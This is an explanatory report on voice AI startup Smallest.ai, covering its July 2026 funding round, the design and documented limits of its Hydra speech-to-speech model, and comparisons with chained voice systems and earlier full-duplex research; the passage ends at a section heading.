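# Smallest.ai's $13 Million Funding Round and Its Attempt to Build Human-Like Voice AI

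## The July 2026 funding round and the company behind it

Smallest.ai is a San Francisco company that makes voice agents, which are programs that can hold a spoken conversation and carry out tasks during it, usually over the phone. It sells them to businesses that make or take many calls, such as lenders and contact centers. On July 30, 2026, the company announced that it had raised $13 million from investors. The same day, it introduced Hydra, a model it hopes will make a call with a machine feel like a call with a person.

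The $13 million is a Series A, the round in which a startup that already has a product and some customers sells its first large block of shares to venture capital firms. Seligman Ventures led the round, and two earlier investors, Sierra Ventures and 3one4 Capital, invested again. The company, which spells its name both Smallest.ai and Smallest AI, gives the longest list of backers in *Announcing our Series A funding*. That list adds six more firms (DeVC, Tiny VC, Mission Street Capital, Schema Ventures, Better Capital and Upsparks Capital) and some angel investors, individuals investing their own money. The announcement gives neither a valuation nor the amount each investor contributed.

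The $21 million in the title of the official press release, *Smallest.ai gets $21 Million in Funding to Build Voice 4.0* (2026), is the total the company has raised since it began. "Voice 4.0" is its marketing name for systems that listen, reason, act and reply in parallel. Nearly all the money beyond the $13 million round came from an $8 million seed round, the first funding a startup raises, often before it has much to sell. The company announced the seed round on October 9, 2025, in *Smallest.ai Raises $8M Seed to Redefine Enterprise Voice AI* (2025). Sierra Ventures led the round, and 3one4 Capital and Better Capital also invested.

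Smallest.ai seems to have raised the $8 million in stages. Venture Intelligence's *Voice AI startup Smallest.ai raises $13-M in series A funding* spreads about $8 million over November 2024 to October 2025. Entrepreneur India's *Smallest.ai Raises USD 13 Mn in Series A Funding* (2026) reports that 3one4 first invested at the "pre-seed" stage, while the company was still working out its research direction. The $13 million and $8 million already add up to $21 million, so the total leaves little room for a separate pre-seed round. The "seed round" of October 2025 was probably the sum of about a year's investments.

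The Series A was done, or close to it, almost five months before the July announcement. On March 6, 2026, The Neon Show, a podcast for founders, released *The First AI Market With 8 Billion Potential Users* (2026), an interview with chief executive Sudarshan Kamath that includes a chapter on raising the Series A from Seligman. By then, according to The Neon Show, Kamath had also turned down a $150 million offer for the whole company. That offer is the nearest thing to a valuation in the coverage, but the show's notes do not name the bidder, and a rejected offer is weaker evidence of the company's value than a completed sale would be.

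In October 2025, StartupTalky's *Smallest.ai Secures $8 Million Seed Funding to Accelerate Global Voice AI Expansion* quoted Ashish Kakran, then a partner at Sierra Ventures, explaining the seed investment in a statement that began "We invested in Smallest.ai because". In July 2026 he again gave the lead investor's statement, now as managing partner at Seligman. As far as public statements can show who was behind each decision, these support the report that he backed the company at Sierra and then led its next round from Seligman. Because he already knew the company well, his opinion of it is better informed but much less independent than a new lead investor's usually is.

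### Founders, staff and customers

Kamath founded Smallest.ai with Akshat Mandloi, its chief technology officer. SiliconANGLE reported in *Voice AI developer Smallest.ai nabs $8M investment* (2025) that both graduated from the Indian Institute of Technology in Guwahati and held engineering jobs at Robert Bosch, the German industrial group. Mandloi was a senior data scientist there and developed deep-learning systems for autonomous vehicles and electric powertrains, according to Seed to Scale's *Akshhat Mandloi*.

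Kamath, who taught himself AI, also has a background in self-driving cars. He trained large models and then compressed them to run in real time on the hardware inside a vehicle, and he found that a model a hundredth of the size could be almost as accurate. The company's name and much of its strategy come from that experience. In CNBC-TV18's *Smallest.ai to use $8 million seed funding to train multimodal AI model* (2025), he called the preference for small language models over large ones a "contrarian approach". The lesson from driving may not carry over to open-ended conversation.

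The founders started in Pune, moved to Bengaluru and then settled in Silicon Valley. Apoorv Sood, who runs the company's sales worldwide, said in Analytics India Magazine's *Why Smallest.ai Took a US First Approach and Not India* that they made the last move because capital comes faster in the United States and Indian customers tend to accept a product once Western customers have.

Sources disagree on when Smallest.ai was founded. CNBC-TV18, Venture Intelligence and Entrepreneur India's *Sierra Ventures Leads USD 8 Mn Round in Voice AI Firm Smallest.ai* give 2023. SiliconANGLE wrote in October 2025 that the founders had started the company "last year", which means 2024. According to the podcast notes, Kamath bought the smallest.ai domain for $100 in 2022, "two years before the company existed", which also implies 2024. A machine-written news digest, *Smallest.ai secures $13 million to develop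 advanced voice AI technology* (2026), gives late 2024.

None of these accounts cites an incorporation record, so the conflict over the founding date remains unresolved. The dates may refer to different events. Kamath may have begun work under the name in 2023. According to the podcast, he put in $150,000 of his own money, got some graphics chips and began training models in 2024. The first outside funding that Venture Intelligence lists came in November of that year. The founding date matters mainly for judging how fast the company has moved. If the later date is right, it went from founding to Series A in under two years.

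The company has grown since the seed round. Kamath told CNBC-TV18 in late October 2025 that he had "just 30 people", and by the time of the Series A notice the staff numbered nearly 60. In the same interview he said that half the seed money, about $4 million, would go into training Hydra and making it robust enough for business use, and the other half into sales in India and North America. He has not published a split for the Series A. In its notice, the company mentions advancing real-time speech-to-speech technology, while Speech Technology's *Smallest.ai Gets $21 Million to Build Voice 4.0* reports a plan to expand in financial services, healthcare, contact centers and business process outsourcing (running call centers and back offices for other firms). The two aims are compatible, but research and sales have to share the same $13 million.

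The named customers changed completely between the rounds. Coverage of the seed round listed the Indian payments company Paytm, the travel site MakeMyTrip, the software company ServiceNow, and Dalmia Cement. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Smallest.ai raises $13M to accelerate the development of its asynchronous voice AI* (2026) listed the business phone system provider RingCentral, the caller-identification app Truecaller, the Indian lender Kogta Financial, and Readymode, which makes dialing software for call centers. The two lists don't show whether the earlier customers stayed, because a company raising money will name its newest and most impressive customers.

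Call volume figures are harder to use. The company's seed press release claimed millions of call minutes a month in banking and financial services alone, but StartupTalky and Entrepreneur India, covering the same round, wrote "thousands" for the whole platform. By August 2026, Kamath claimed more than a billion minutes across ten or more enterprises. If most of those minutes came after the seed announcement, the average is around 100 million a month, or over 30 million three-minute calls. Entrepreneur India also reported in August 2026 that the company handles "millions of voice interactions each month". The two figures are compatible if "millions" means tens of millions, or if the minutes include speech that customers generate inside their own products, but the company has not explained what it counts.

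The only published revenue figure comes from Venture Intelligence, which reports operating income of about 93 lakh rupees (roughly $110,000) for the Indian financial year that ended in March 2025, before both announcements. It reports profit after tax of about 4 lakh rupees (less than $5,000) for the same year. Such figures normally come from Indian company filings and may leave out business booked in the United States.

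### The savings claims

Smallest.ai's best-known sales argument is that it saves customers money. In July, SiliconANGLE credited the company's technology with cutting customers' support costs "by as much as 80% in some cases". At the time of the seed round, StartupTalky had listed a cost reduction of up to 80%, a tenfold improvement in "agent productivity" and savings of over $10 million a year for large organizations.

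Neither article gives a baseline or period for the 80% figure, or names a customer who achieved it. It is unclear whether the figure refers to the cost of a call, of a solved problem or of a whole support department, and whether it includes the price of the software and the calls that people had to finish. "Agent" might mean a human employee or a program. The 80% figure was already circulating in 2025, when the company was naming different customers, so it is unlikely to have been measured at RingCentral or Truecaller, although SiliconANGLE mentions it in the same sentence as those companies.

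If software handles a share *a* of all calls from start to finish, at a fraction *c* of what each would cost with a person, the total bill falls by *a*(1 − *c*). An 80% reduction therefore requires software to handle at least 80% of calls even if it costs nothing, and about 89% if it costs a tenth as much as a person. Tenfold productivity, read as ten times as many calls per human employee, requires 90%. The two claims are thus compatible in a contact center where people take only one call in ten. That is conceivable for a narrow line of business such as delivery updates, but much harder to believe for a whole support department, especially as the calls left for people are likely to be the long and difficult ones.

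The published case studies do not fill the gap. *How a Leading Real Estate Platform 10x'd Their Operational Efficiency* identifies the customer only as "Leading Real Estate Company".

 That leaves no way to check the tenfold figure in the title.

Smallest.ai has published much more about Kogta Financial, which uses its agents mainly to collect debts. Kogta's agents have placed more than 40 million calls, of which 5.47 million, or about one in seven, connected. At peak they run over 130 calls at once, with a failure rate of 0.2%, and latency fell by about half after Kogta switched to Electron, Smallest.ai's small language model. These are operating data from a named customer, but Smallest.ai chose which to publish. They don't cover costs or productivity, and they come mainly from debt collection rather than customer support.

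Entrepreneur India also reports the company's claim that it has cut the cost of running text-to-speech from about $0.20 a minute to $0.01. This twentyfold drop is separate from the 80% saving and applies to Smallest.ai's own expense for one component. How much it lowers a customer's support costs depends on pricing and the other costs of a call.

### One phone call through a voice agent

Suppose a woman calls a clothing shop to return a jacket. Some years ago, she would have reached a phone tree and pressed two for returns. According to the company's history of the field, as reported by Speech Technology, phone trees were followed by bots that could match a caller's words to a simple request, and then by the present generation, which uses language models. Now a voice asks how it can help, and she answers, "I want to return an order. It's number four four seven... one nine."

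Her audio goes first to a speech-to-text (STT) model, which transcribes it as it arrives, so most of the text is ready before she finishes speaking. Smallest.ai's STT model, Pulse, produces its first text in under 300 milliseconds, according to the company.

She stops in the middle of the order number to look at her receipt. The software has to determine whether she has finished speaking, a task engineers call turn detection. The crudest method is to reply after a fixed period of silence. If that period were half a second, the agent would interrupt her here and ask for the number again. Waiting two seconds might avoid the interruption, but would add two seconds of silence before every reply. Better methods also use the words (a three-digit order number looks incomplete) and the pitch of the voice, which often falls at the end of an English statement.

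Once the turn is over, the transcript goes to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. The shop has given the model instructions, including the rules for returns. The model has no record of order 44719, so it looks the order up with a tool call, a request to outside software in a fixed format. The shop's database sends back the item and the delivery date, and the model uses them to write a reply offering to email a return label. If the caller agrees, a second tool call creates the label. Mistakes at this stage have consequences outside the conversation, since one wrong digit in the transcript can attach the refund to someone else's order.

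A text-to-speech (TTS) model then turns the written reply into audio. Most TTS models generate speech one token, or unit of data, at a time. SiliconANGLE reported in 2025 that Smallest.ai's Lightning generates several at once, and the company says the model produces ten seconds of speech in 100 milliseconds.

A chained system, which engineers also call a cascade, runs speech-to-text, a language model and text-to-speech in sequence. A working product has more parts. News Arena's *Smallest.ai gets $21-million funding to build voice AI* (2026) also lists orchestration layers, which pass data between the models; memory systems, which keep track of what came before; and guardrails, which restrict what the agent may say or do.

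The delay a caller notices is voice-to-voice latency, the time from the end of her speech to the start of the agent's reply. Entrepreneur India says a conversation begins to feel less natural when this delay reaches 200 to 300 milliseconds, but gives no source. By Smallest.ai's own figures, the first transcript takes 300 milliseconds, Electron takes 53 to begin its answer and Lightning takes 100, for a total of about 450, which is above that range. This total is only a rough guide. It overstates the delay because the stages overlap, with transcription well under way before the caller stops speaking, but it also leaves out turn detection, the phone network and the wait for the shop's database.

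The agent starts reading the return instructions, and the caller interrupts: "No, sorry, the other jacket." This kind of interruption is called a barge-in. The software has to stop the audio at once, discard the rest of the reply, and record how much of the reply she heard. Without that record, the language model will continue as if she had heard all the instructions.

A little later she says "mm-hm" while the agent is speaking. This is a backchannel, a short sound that shows attention without taking the turn, so the agent should keep talking. An agent that treats every sound from the caller as a barge-in will keep stopping mid-sentence. Callers also expect to hear backchannels while they speak. A caller who explains at length what is wrong with a jacket and hears nothing may well stop to ask whether anyone is there.

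A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, though vendors use the term for different degrees of this ability. Fortune (2026) describes full-duplex systems as technology for fluid conversation in which users can interrupt the AI mid-sentence. A chained system that handles interruptions well would fit that description. Under a stricter definition, the system would have to keep processing the caller's speech while it speaks, so that it could say "mm-hm" during an explanation or start looking up an order before the caller finishes the sentence.

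A speech-to-speech model replaces the three-model chain with one model that takes in audio and produces audio, without requiring a transcript in between. The caller's tone can then affect the reply directly, whereas a plain transcript shows a cheerful "fine" and an angry one as the same word. The tool call remains because the shop's database still requires the order number as text. Hydra is Smallest.ai's speech-to-speech model.

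## Smallest.ai's case for one model that listens and speaks

Smallest.ai attributes the pauses and missed cues in calls like this to the way engineers connect the models, and argues that making those models larger cannot fix the problem. *World Models for Voice*, the company's position paper, gives its fullest account and starts with how people converse. A listener begins interpreting a sentence at its first words, guesses where it is going and often has a reply ready before it ends. People also act while they listen, as when a support worker starts searching for an account before the caller has finished reading out the number. And they talk while they listen, murmuring "mm-hm" or finishing each other's sentences.

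A chained system has to do these things in order. Engineers can shorten and overlap the stages, but the company argues that a minimum delay always remains. A diagram in the paper compares two agents answering the same question about a parcel. The chained agent starts answering 3.8 seconds after the caller stops. The other agent says "mhm" partway through the question, looks up the parcel while the caller is still talking, and answers after 0.2 seconds. The diagram is best read as an illustration of the company's goal, because the company describes no experiment behind either number, and its technical summary of the finished model, Smallest AI's *Hydra*, gives an average of about 1.6 seconds for answers that need a tool call.

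The argument about tone is harder to answer. A spoken "hello" lasts about 400 milliseconds and has a pitch and an emphasis. A transcript omits all of this, and no language model, however large, can recover it from the text. A chain can preserve some of this information with labels. Smallest.ai's own Pulse detects emotion, so it could in principle pass on "angry" along with the words. But one label for a whole sentence leaves out which word the caller stressed and where she hesitated.

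Smallest.ai wants to go beyond merging the three models and build a system that listens, thinks, speaks and uses tools all at once. Its paper names several research systems, including AudioPaLM and SpeechGPT, that handle speech within a single model and so keep more of the tone. According to the company, these systems still wait for the speaker to finish, then take in no audio while they work out and deliver a reply. In the funding announcement, Kamath said his industry had concentrated on larger models when "the real challenge is architectural".

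A machine does not necessarily have to process conversation the way people do, though. A computer can do some things in a fifth of a second that would take a person far longer. If a chain did all its work in the gap between turns, it would seem to the caller to have been thinking all along. Parallel processing is therefore one of several ways to reply quickly, and only measurement can show whether it is the best. But for an agent to speak while the caller is still talking, such as by saying "mm-hm" at the right point in an explanation, some part of the system must follow the explanation as it happens.

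Smallest.ai also makes this argument through the name Voice 4.0, which places Hydra in a history of voice systems. Speech Technology reports that the company labels phone trees Voice 1.0, the bots that followed them 2.0, today's chained agents 3.0, and parallel systems such as Hydra 4.0. The numbering omits the merged speech-to-speech models discussed in the company's own paper, which are not chains and, in the company's view, not parallel either. Yet these models compete closely with Hydra. In *Speech to Speech API*, a guide for developers, Smallest.ai says Hydra "fills the same role" as OpenAI's Realtime API, which already lets developers build on a speech-to-speech model. For a buyer, comparing Hydra with these models is a more demanding test than comparing it only with Voice 3.0 agents.

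### The preference for small models

Kamath was arguing for small models well before Hydra existed. In *Are smaller models the path to AGI?*, Kamath (2024) disputed the belief that scaling up language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a person. He compared the trillion or so parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) that people attributed to OpenAI's GPT-4 with the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. He reasoned that size could not be the key if GPT-4 had more parameters than the brain has neurons and still could not plan like a chimpanzee.

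That comparison is weaker than it looks. A parameter is more like a connection between neurons than a neuron, and common estimates put the brain's connections at around a hundred trillion, which would make the brain by far the larger system. Kamath's experience of shrinking driving models is better evidence, though it comes from a narrower task. According to the notes to The Neon Show, it taught him that most of the data that goes into large models is noise, and that a small model trained without that noise can match a much larger one.

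Smallest AI's *Artificial Special Intelligence*, published in January 2026, turned this preference into a theory. It proposed replacing one large general model with a collection of small ones, each suited to a narrow set of tasks, that would share a memory, work asynchronously and keep learning. The paper bases this design on the division of labor in an economy, where people specialize even though most could learn many trades.

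This theory doesn't fit Hydra well. A chained voice agent is already a team of specialists, and Hydra replaces them with a single model, so someone persuaded by the January paper could reasonably prefer the chain. In *World Models for Voice*, Smallest AI redefines "special intelligence" as a compact model that can quickly specialize through use, and explicitly sets aside the older sense of a model tuned for a narrow field.

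The two papers share the idea of separating intelligence from memory. A large language model stores facts in its parameters, so it may well be able to give the exact dimensions of an iPhone, while most people would have to measure one. Smallest.ai wants its models to learn how to reason, hold a conversation and detect when they lack a fact, then fetch that fact from a database or another outside tool. This makes sense for a clothing shop, because its order records change by the minute and no model could have learned them in training.

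*World Models for Voice* claims that a model of this kind can have the same conversational ability as a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters while being a hundred to a thousand times smaller. For a 300-billion-parameter language model, that would mean a model of 300 million to 3 billion parameters. The paper includes no experiment comparing the two kinds of model. According to Smallest AI's homepage, *AGI under 10B parameters*, the company's models already outperform language models 100 to 1,000 times their size. The homepage lists Electron at under 3 billion parameters and gives no size for Hydra.

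Some questions need more reasoning than a small model can do, and looking up a fact will not help. One remedy is to pass those questions to a larger model, as OpenAI does in GPT-Live, the voice model it introduced in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑Live*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-Live delegates work such as web searches and deeper reasoning to GPT-5.5 and can keep talking while it waits for the result.

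Smallest.ai's technical accounts of Hydra describe no such hand-off. The tools and external memory they describe supply information, and Hydra does the reasoning. A customer could build a hand-off by offering Hydra a larger model as a tool, since the customer's own software carries out each tool call. The company came closest to announcing one in October 2025, when CNBC-TV18 reported that it was working with OpenAI to explore how their systems might collaborate in a "multi-agent framework". Hydra's later documentation contains nothing similar.

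Smallest.ai is working toward a more ambitious solution, in which the model keeps learning during calls. Hydra would predict how a conversation will continue, compare the prediction with what happens, and adjust its parameters to reduce the error. The company says early results are encouraging but gives none, and concedes that the problem is "not fully solved". The published list of Hydra's features does not include this ability.

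### How Hydra turns sound into a reply

According to Smallest AI's product page *Meet Hydra*, the model receives sound as a stream of 16,000 measurements a second. A component that the company calls a conversational tokenizer splits this stream into frames of about 50 milliseconds, or about 800 measurements, and turns each frame into a compact set of numbers called a latent representation. This is meant to preserve the words, rhythm, timing and emotion of the speech, as well as the characteristics of the speaker's voice.

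Many speech models round each piece of sound to the nearest entry in a fixed list. Smallest.ai says Hydra uses continuous values instead, which should preserve more of a voice's detail, but the company has published no comparison showing how much more.

The frames go to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. With each new frame, the transformer updates its internal state, a running record of the conversation, and begins forming possible replies. Hydra can do this before the caller finishes because the frames are causal, meaning they depend only on sound that has already arrived. When she says "I want to return", her sentence could continue in several ways. The word "jacket" and then the order number narrow the possibilities, and the model refines its candidate replies as she speaks. A decoder then produces speech or text from the state, with no transcript in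 between.

*World Models for Voice* describes a more elaborate design. The internal state works like a video game's physics engine, which tracks every object whether or not it is on screen. Hydra's would track who is speaking, what each speaker believes, what they have agreed on and whose turn it is. Listening, thinking, speaking and tool use run as four independent loops that read and write this shared state. The design needs rules for handling conflicting updates, such as when the shop's database returns the details of one jacket just as the caller says she meant another. The paper mentions "well-defined interfaces" between the loops but doesn't describe them.

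Smallest AI's *Meet Hydra, our full duplex model* gives a third, different account. It calls Hydra "one continuous model, not three stitched together", but the diagram beside those words has two parts. One merges speech recognition with a language model, and the other is a conversational text-to-speech model. These could be the transformer and the decoder under other names. If the first part passes its internal state to the second, the reply can carry a tone that suits the caller's. If it passes text, Hydra has removed only one of the chain's two hand-offs. The name "text-to-speech" suggests that it passes text, but the first product page describes a decoder that works directly from the internal state, and the company has not cleared this up.

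The same page's argument about memory is weak. It says that the language model in a chain sees only the text of the current turn, so details from early in a call are lost. But developers of chained systems can give the language model the whole transcript each time. At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk comes to 9,000 words, which current models read without difficulty. An hour of audio at 20 frames a second comes to 72,000 frames. Hydra may compress or discard older frames, but on these numbers remembering a long call is, if anything, harder for a model that works on sound. The argument is stronger against systems that summarize the transcript, because a summary can drop a date or a correction.

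Outsiders cannot check most of this. Smallest.ai has not disclosed Hydra's size or training data, or released its weights, the learned parameters that others would need to run and examine the model. Customers can reach Hydra only through the company's servers, so the claim in *World Models for Voice* that the design suits consumer graphics chips is also untested in public. Developers can, however, see the messages that pass between their software and Hydra during a call.

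### One interruption, event by event

That stream shows how Hydra handles a barge-in, and Smallest AI's *Turn detection & barge-in* lists the messages in order. In the jacket call from the previous section, for example, the agent is reading out return instructions for the wrong jacket when the caller says, "No, sorry, the other jacket."

1. The shop's software has been sending sound from the caller's line all along, including while the agent talks. The server detects her voice and reports that speech has started, with the time in milliseconds since the call began.
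2. The server cancels the reply in progress and marks it as interrupted.
3. The caller stops. The server reports that speech has stopped, and stores the sound between the two reports as her turn.
4. If the model needs a tool, the call to it comes here, after the end of her speech and before any audio of the answer. The shop's software looks up the other order and returns the result.
5. The server announces a new response and sends it in chunks of audio, followed by a message that the response is complete.

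The agent may keep talking after its reply is canceled, because the shop's software may already hold several unplayed chunks of audio. Smallest.ai warns developers that these will keep playing unless they discard them. Its sample code discards them when the new response begins, which happens only after the caller has finished speaking, so a developer who copied the code exactly could leave the agent talking over her until the leftover audio ran out. Clearing the queue as soon as she starts speaking would avoid this. The documented sequence also has no message reporting how much of the old reply she heard.

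Smallest AI calls this arrangement full-duplex in its documentation, and explains in the *Speech to Speech API* guide that the term means the user can speak over the model. The company's argument relies on several stronger abilities than this.

| Ability | What the developer documentation shows |
|---|---|
| Sound travels both ways at once | Yes. The customer's software keeps sending audio while the agent speaks |
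| The caller can interrupt | Yes. Speech over the agent cancels its reply |
| The model prepares a reply while the caller speaks | Nothing either way. The messages would look the same with or without it |
| The model calls a tool before the caller finishes | No. The tool call follows the end of the caller's speech |
| The agent keeps talking through a caller's "mm-hm" | No. Cancellation is the only documented result of speech over the agent |
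| The agent says "mm-hm" while the caller speaks | No. Each reply to a caller follows the end of her turn |

A "no" here means that the documentation does not show the ability, though Hydra may still have it. Smallest AI says on its product page that it trains and tests Hydra on backchannels such as "mm-hm", background speech and remarks to other people in the room, and that the model must determine whether to stop, continue, yield or resume. Perhaps the server recognizes an "mm-hm" and never reports it as speech. The documentation says that background noise sometimes triggers a false start, which the server later marks as incomplete, but it doesn't say whether this cuts off the agent's sentence. A recording of Hydra talking through a backchannel would show that it can handle the simplest case, but the three demonstrations listed on the product page cover an interruption with a correction,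 a patient's allergy recalled later in a call, and an order return.

It is also possible that the messages do not show everything the model can do. Developers who have used other voice products expect a conversation to arrive as a series of turns, and a company that wants them to switch has good reason to present it that way. Even so, most of the advantage shown in the parcel diagram comes from making the tool call to look up the parcel while the caller is still speaking, and a customer who builds on the documented sequence does not get that.

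### Release and stated limits

Hydra came out gradually. In October 2025 Kamath told CNBC-TV18 that the company was releasing it. On May 23, 2026, the company announced in *Hydra*, a release note in its developer documentation, that the model was "now live", with six voices and a sample program that anyone with an account key could try. SiliconANGLE described the model as debuting with the funding news on July 30, nearly ten weeks later. On August 20 the company deprecated the original, unnumbered release, meaning it still worked but developers should move off it. By the fall the company offered versions 1.0 and 1.1 and recommended 1.1.

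The later releases could break products built on the first. None of the six launch voices is among the fourteen in version 1.0 or the ten in version 1.1. According to the model card, the unnumbered model name now leads to version 1.0, and the server rejects any voice it does not recognize. A product built on the May sample code, which requests a voice called "wren", would therefore apparently get an error. Such changes are normal for an experimental product, but they would be awkward for a bank using the model on its phone line.

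In November 2026 the product page still offered Hydra in a "limited beta", and customers had to call the sales team for access, but the model card lists its English as "production". Smallest.ai has not said how many customers use Hydra in live calls. The call volumes it reports are mostly evidence about its older products, because Hydra had been available for only about three months when Kamath claimed a billion minutes, and Kogta's debt-collection agents run on Electron.

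Hydra supports only English, though the company says other languages will follow. That rules it out for much of the Indian market, where Smallest.ai found its early customers and callers often use other languages or switch between two in one sentence. Pulse, by comparison, supports 38 languages.

Smallest.ai lists other weaknesses on its product page. Hydra can be inconsistent with rare names, acronyms, technical terms and codes that mix letters and digits. It has no reliable way to force an exact pronunciation, which is a problem for a pharmacy whose agent has to name a drug. It handles direct interruptions and backchannels better than background voices or a caller who turns to speak to someone else. Its results also vary a good deal by industry, and retail was the weakest of the three the company tested. Several of these weaknesses could affect the woman with the jacket, who is calling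 a shop, has an order number to read out and may have a television on.

The missing transcript is also a limitation, although the company presents it as a strength. In 2025 Kamath described Hydra as taking in and producing both speech and text, but the hosted version returns no transcript, so a business that has to keep one must run the recording through Pulse afterward. The release note recommends Hydra where speed matters most, and the older chain of Pulse, Electron and Lightning where a customer needs text during the call, wants to use its own language model or works with regulated content. The chain will therefore often be the recommended choice for lenders and healthcare companies, two of the groups that Smallest.ai most wants to reach with its new money.

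### Full-duplex models before Hydra

Smallest.ai states in *World Models for Voice*, "Every current voice architecture operates in half-duplex mode," meaning that other systems can listen or speak but not both at once. It adds that Hydra's conversations have the same structure as human ones "for the first time". Both statements are wrong, because researchers had described full-duplex speech models in 2024.

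One of them is Moshi, from the French research lab Kyutai. According to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *SALMONN-omni*, Moshi turns speech into discrete tokens and uses a single transformer to model two parallel streams, one for incoming speech and one for outgoing speech. Because both streams are always running, the model can listen while it talks. *World Models for Voice* cites neither Moshi nor SALMONN-omni, though it cites three merged speech models that take turns.

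SALMONN-omni, which Yu and colleagues built at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and the University of Cambridge, is even closer to what Smallest.ai describes. It also passes continuous representations between its parts instead of discrete speech tokens. The model divides a conversation into short blocks of equal length. In each block, an encoder converts the incoming sound, and a language model reads everything heard so far and generates a fixed number of internal word representations. If the model is in its speaking state, a synthesizer turns these into a block of speech. Two special markers, one to start speaking and one to stop, switch the model between states. The incoming sound includes the model's own voice, which it has to learn to ignore.

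The difficulty is what the language model should produce while it has nothing to say. Yu and colleagues did not want to train it on endless repetitions of a "silence" symbol, which might have damaged its output in general. They trained the model to make the following quantity as small as possible:

*L* = *λ*₁*L*₁ + *λ*₂*L*₂ + *λ*₃*L*₃

Here *L*₁ is the error in the model's text and *L*₂ the error in its speech. *L*₃ grows as the model becomes less likely to produce the marker that switches its state. The weight *λ*₃ is negative, so the model reduces the total by avoiding that marker when it should stay in its current state. Its output at those moments is otherwise unconstrained. Yu and colleagues call this "thinking" and compare it to a person's unspoken thoughts, though they report no test of whether it contains any reasoning.

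Their demonstrations include the behavior that Hydra's documentation leaves out. In one, the model asks which animal the listener prefers and reads a list aloud. It stops when the listener names an animal on the list, but keeps reading when the listener says "bed". In another, they trained the model to stop at the word "yes", and it keeps talking when the listener says "wow". These are single examples from simulated conversations, with no success rates, and the training speech came largely from audiobooks. The examples show that the design can produce the behavior, but not how often it would do so on a noisy phone line.

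Kyutai has since built MoshiRAG, which lets a full-duplex model retrieve knowledge asynchronously, much as Smallest.ai proposes to do with its external memory. In June 2026, Kyutai described on its blog further training to make full-duplex models better at interaction. NVIDIA's NemotronLabs VoiceChat, another openly documented full-duplex model, also dates from 2026. By the time of the funding announcement, Fortune was reporting that teams across the voice industry were focusing on full-duplex systems.

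Smallest.ai states the claim more carefully on its homepage, where it calls Hydra "one of the world's first fully functional" full-duplex models that handle both speech and text. Whether this is accurate depends largely on what "fully functional" means. The SALMONN-omni demonstrations include no tool calls or long business calls, and Smallest.ai had a hosted product with tool calls in its documentation more than six weeks before GPT-Live appeared. It can fairly claim to have been early in selling this combination to businesses. But the idea of one model that listens while it speaks was about a year and a half old by then, and other laboratories had published more detail about how to build it.

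## The case for chained and two-part systems

The chained system was still the most common design for voice agents in late 2025, according to Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025). Twilio, which connects business software to the phone network, has a commercial interest in this design because it sells services for building such chains, but its main argument doesn't depend on its neutrality. A chain is modular, so its builder can inspect, test or replace one part without touching the others.

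Suppose the clothing shop sends a refund to the wrong customer. In a chain, staff can read the exact text that the language model received and the tool call it wrote in response. If the order number in the transcript is right, the language model made the mistake; otherwise, the speech-to-text model did. The shop can also transcribe a recording of a Hydra call afterward, but a different model produces that transcript, so its order number may differ from the one Hydra recognized. In a chain, a filter can also check the language model's reply before the caller hears it and catch promises that the shop never makes.

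Testing and replacing parts are easier too. The shop can run last month's transcripts through a new language model overnight and compare the answers with the old ones, without placing any calls. If the speech-to-text model transcribes a regional accent poorly, the shop can change supplier for that part alone.

The choice of language model is narrower than it sounds, because the strongest models do best when they reason at length before answering, which leaves a caller waiting in silence. *PhoneLLM Alpha 1*, a language model made for the middle of a voice chain, is a response to this problem. Its developers had found a shortage of models that were both quick and accurate with tool calls. Chains also take work to assemble, and Ashish Kakran, the lead investor in the Series A, told SiliconANGLE that Smallest.ai's customers "don't need to waste time stitching models together". Twilio's own count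 partly supports him, since it shows that one reply from a chain takes at least ten trips across a network, eight of them between the services that make up the agent.

### Smallest.ai's own chain

Smallest.ai accepts part of the argument for chained systems, since it still recommends its own to customers who need text during a call, such as for analytics or custom information retrieval.

The chain starts with Pulse, the speech-to-text model. Smallest AI's *Pulse* lists 21 languages for live transcription, eleven of them still in beta, rather than the 38 in earlier descriptions. Pulse can label who is speaking and, in English and Hindi, replace names, phone numbers and card numbers with placeholders, which is useful to a lender that has to store transcripts. Emotion labels and built-in turn detection require a separate model, Pulse 2.0. In the company's own test on English and Hindi contact-center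 recordings, Pulse got about 11.5% of words wrong, and such errors pass to the language model.

Electron, the language model, reads and writes only text. It can take in 32,768 tokens at once, enough for the transcript of an hour-long English call with plenty of room for the shop's rules. Smallest AI's *Electron* claims that the model supports 70 languages and is competitive with leading alternatives on internal evaluations, but doesn't publish the scores. Electron accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's models, so a developer can switch to it by changing a server address, a key and a model name, and can leave about as easily. The chained design lets a bank filter Electron's output, but the bank has to supply the filter because Smallest.ai applies no content moderation.

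Lightning, the text-to-speech model, shows what replacing one part involves. Version 3.1 has 217 voices and can clone a new one from 5 to 15 seconds of speech. Smallest AI's *Lightning v3.1* gives November 30, 2026, as that version's scheduled retirement date and tells customers to move to its successor, Smallest AI's *Lightning v3.1 Pro*, which covers 31 languages. Customers can keep their transcription, instructions and tools as they are. The voices need more care because the two versions have different catalogs. Pairing a Pro voice with the old model name can produce wrong or invented speech, and the server does not yet reject the mismatch.

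### Why ten seconds in a tenth of a second is not the caller's wait

The company's best-known speed claim is that its Lightning model can generate up to 10 seconds of audio in 100 milliseconds. The claim appeared in the press release *Smallest.ai launches Lightning* (November 2024), and SiliconANGLE repeated it in July 2026. The company's article *Lightning* expresses it as a real-time factor of 0.01, which is generation time divided by the length of the speech (0.1 ÷ 10). This measures throughput, or how much speech a machine produces per second of work. Throughput greatly affects the company's costs because it helps determine how many chips a given number of calls requires.

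The caller's wait depends on when the first sound arrives. After that, the model only has to stay ahead of playback. According to Smallest AI's *Performance*, the newer Lightning v3.1 takes about 3 seconds to synthesize a 10-second utterance, thirty times as long as the 2024 claim, yet it delivers its first audio after about 200 milliseconds. It already generates speech more than three times as fast as it plays, so doubling its throughput would not shorten the wait unless the first chunk also came sooner.

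If the original Lightning did finish a whole clip in 100 milliseconds, the delay before its first sound was no longer than that. But the figure covered only the last stage of the chain, turning existing text into speech, and excluded network delay. Smallest.ai measures the 200 milliseconds from a computer in the same cloud region as its servers, and warns that a test from a distant laptop typically gives 500 to 800.

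### A latency budget for one reply

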